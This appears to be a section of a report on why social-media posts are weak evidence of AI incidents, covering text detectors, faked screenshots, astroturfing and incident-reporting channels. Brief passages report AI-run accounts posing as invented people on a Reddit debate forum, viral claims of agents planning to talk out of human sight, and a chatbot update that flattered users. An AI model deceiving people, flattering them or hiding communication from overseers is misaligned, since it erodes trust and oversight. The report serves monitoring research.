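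Fast-DetectGPT performed poorly on newer models in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), which applied it and a second detector, Binoculars, to 223,775 comments. Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect only GPT-4o's writing, and its results suggested that machine-written comments had fallen by 5.7% in communities where people seek information, relative to other communities. Binoculars, which could also detect Claude Sonnet 4's writing, did not show this fall.

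Measurements from 2024 may also be badly out of date. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by about eight percentage points a year. These estimates cover the web in general, so they can't be applied directly to X or Reddit.

Even a fairly accurate detector makes a poor filter when machine-written posts are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the human ones. It would flag 160 machine-written posts and 196 human ones, so deleting every flagged post would remove more human posts than machine-written ones.

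Such mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested an old OpenAI detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. Some of the flagged posts may really have been machine-written, but a filter like this could leave autistic users slightly under-represented.

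Researchers need to know whether the reported incident happened, and no text detector can establish that. Someone may use ChatGPT to tidy up a true complaint, and people can also make up incidents and write the posts themselves.

Accounts designed to deceive can go unnoticed for months. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-controlled accounts on r/changemyview, a debating community, from late 2024 to early 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some written as invented people such as a trauma counsellor. Moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers told them.

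### Faked screenshots of Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google started showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its US search results. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of terrible advice. Some were real, including a suggestion to add glue to pizza sauce, which came from an old joke on Reddit. Others were fake, including one in which Google appeared to answer a search about depression by suggesting a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. The New York Times mentioned that screenshot in an article, then issued a correction after Google said the result had never appeared.

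In its account of the episode, Google admitted some of the errors and said that faked screenshots about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant had also spread widely. The real and fake examples were about equally absurd, so judging by plausibility would not have told them apart. Any screening that relies on a language model's assessment of a single post, including the Observatory's, has this weakness.

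Outsiders also had to take Google's word for which screenshots were fake. Google could check its logs, but it had an obvious interest in calling the worst examples fake. Its admissions make its account more believable, but they don't prove that all of its denials were true.

As people become more suspicious, they may reject genuine evidence too. Members of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community, vote on whether images are real. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) found that the odds of the community mistaking a real image for an AI-made one grew by about 16% a month. A researcher who excludes posts because of replies such as "this is fake" could therefore discard more and more real incidents.

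An invented story can enter an incident database even with no screenshot to support it. In July 2026, the OECD monitor added an entry about a software company that had reportedly fired more than 90% of its developers because Claude Fable 5 could do most of their work. The entry attributes the claim to a viral Reddit post. The story may be true, but both opponents of AI and promoters of Claude would have had a reason to invent it.

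### Why AI products attract campaigns and storms mostly don't

Disasters attract false posts as well. During Hurricane Harvey, a doctored photograph of a shark on a flooded Houston highway spread widely, and Yao and colleagues found advertisers adding hurricane hashtags to unrelated posts. These people wanted attention, and hardly anyone gains from making it look as if I-10 flooded instead of I-45, so such posts add noise without consistently pointing to one road.

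An AI company can gain customers if a competitor's product looks dangerous. Investors betting on a company's share price, loyal fans and people who oppose AI altogether may also want to influence public opinion of a product. In the earlier example, only 45 invented posts would make tutoring app A look as faulty as the coding agent.

Some campaigns have promoted an AI product. After DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a new model in January 2025, the network-analysis firm Graphika reported that accounts belonging to Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media had amplified praise for it. These accounts identified themselves openly, so a researcher could easily exclude them. If nobody did, the extra posts could look like a spike or, once part of the baseline, hide a later rise in complaints.

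Alarming stories about AI can also be marketing. Soon after Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, people spread screenshots that appeared to show agents planning to talk where humans couldn't read their messages. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, investigated three of the most viral screenshots. He reported that two were linked to people marketing messaging apps for AI agents, and that the third showed a post that did not exist. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a guide to detecting loss of control from public sources, lists marketing hype as an obstacle to recognising this kind of coordination between agents.

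Evidence of companies attacking each other is much weaker. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that other companies had "astroturfed" OpenAI, meaning they had faked grassroots opinion against it, but he offered no proof. He was commenting on a wave of Reddit posts from people switching from Claude Code to Codex. He said the posts had felt fake to him, even though he knew Codex was growing quickly. Claude's answers had got worse in the preceding weeks, so many users had a good reason to switch. Sudden, similar-sounding complaints can come from either a campaign or a real fault.

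### What each remedy can fix

Weighting by population is the usual correction when a survey reaches too many people of one kind:

**weight = group's share of the product's users ÷ group's share of the people posting**

If people over 65 are 10% of a chatbot's users but write 1% of the posts, researchers can correct for this by weighting each of their posts ten times. This assumes that the few older people who post have the same problems as those who don't, which is doubtful if the ones on X are unusually good with computers. Weighting also can't correct for a group that posts nothing. In a sample of 100 posts, only one would come from someone over 65, and it would count ten times even if it were fake. Researchers would usually have to guess each poster's age too.

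Account checks can remove crude bots, such as accounts created yesterday that post the same sentence hundreds of times. They are less effective against accounts with a plausible history, or real people who take money to post. A blue tick on X doesn't prove that an account is genuine, because anyone can buy one. Since November 2025, X has also displayed the country where an account is based, but this can be wrong if the user travels or uses software that hides their location. Strict checks would also exclude many honest reports, because people often create a new, anonymous Reddit account before describing something embarrassing.

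Requiring a shared chat link would remove most doctored evidence, but it would also exclude nearly all reports about coding agents and many about intimate conversations, which people are unlikely to publish in full. A real link can still mislead if the user set out to get a bad answer. Dai and colleagues found that some examples of ChatGPT's flattery came from users deliberately testing its limits.

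A researcher who contacts the poster can get the date, the product version and sometimes the full log. One researcher could probably contact everyone who wrote one of the Observatory's 895 highest-scoring posts, but not everyone who wrote one of the 183,420 that passed its screening. People who reply may differ from those who don't, and someone determined to deceive can lie in the reply too. Contacting posters also conflicts with protecting their privacy, since Shaffer Shane and colleagues remove usernames before anyone reviews the posts.

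Reproducing a fault is the most convincing check, because it doesn't depend on trusting the person who reported it. It works well when a fault occurs nearly every time, but rare faults are hard to reproduce. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries 100 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. The company may also have changed the product by then, as OpenAI did within days of the update that made its chatbot flatter users. Reproducing the fault shows that the product can fail in this way, but not that it harmed the person who posted.

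Dai and colleagues propose a dedicated channel, which they call aggregated individual reporting. It has three parts:

1. People who use a particular AI system, or whom it affects, report their own experiences with it.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns.
3. If a pattern meets a condition, the administrator acts on it, for example by investigating or by asking the company to withdraw an update.

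An AI company could run a reporting system for its own product, as could an organisation that uses the product or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A hospital, for example, could let staff report errors in an AI note-taking tool and attach both the original text and their corrections. Knowing which product the reports concern removes much of the difficulty of attribution, and the form could also ask for the version, the date and a conversation ID. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

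Independent incident reporting may be most needed where no company monitors how a model is used. When someone runs an openly available model on their own computer, its developer may have no record of what it did. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting that covers openly available models and agents.

A dedicated reporting channel would still rely on volunteers. People can't report a harm they haven't noticed, the most confident and best-informed users would probably report the most, and publicity would also affect reporting. If a bank had rejected someone's application, the channel could collect that person's race and income, which posts rarely include. Those details could reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see, but the administrator would need to know how many people from each group had applied.

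False reports would also get in. Dai and colleagues cite the US vaccine register, VAERS, as a model. A doctor, James Laidler, once reported to VAERS that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and his report was accepted. Staff later contacted him and removed it with his permission. They noticed it because the claim was ridiculous, but a competitor's invented complaint about a chatbot would be much more believable.

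### Getting access to the posts

X ended free academic access in 2023 and introduced pay-per-use pricing in early 2026, initially at about half a cent for each post read. At that price, the 3.39 million posts that the Observatory collected would cost about $17,000. X also restricts how researchers may share the text of posts, so they often publish only the posts' ID numbers. Anyone who wants to check their work then has to pay to retrieve the posts again, and some will have disappeared.

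Rowe and colleagues drew their 5.7 million Reddit posts from an existing web crawl run by an organisation with which some of them are affiliated, so other researchers would need a comparable source. The crawl followed Reddit's instructions to automated visitors, dealt with deleted posts and captured only some of the comments. In line with Reddit's terms, the public dataset contains summaries instead of the original posts. The summaries protect people's privacy, but outsiders can't use them to check whether the model interpreted a post correctly or to search for a product's exact name.

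The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two more ways to get platform data. Platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request data that isn't public. In both cases, the research must be on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. A study of suicidal users and chatbots might qualify, but one on deleted code probably wouldn't.

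These rights have limits in practice. X is a designated platform, but Reddit was not one when the second route opened. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for putting unnecessary barriers between researchers and public data. Non-public data from X could show whether the same people controlled a group of accounts, which would help expose a campaign. But it wouldn't include another company's chatbot logs, so it usually couldn't show whether a screenshot was real.
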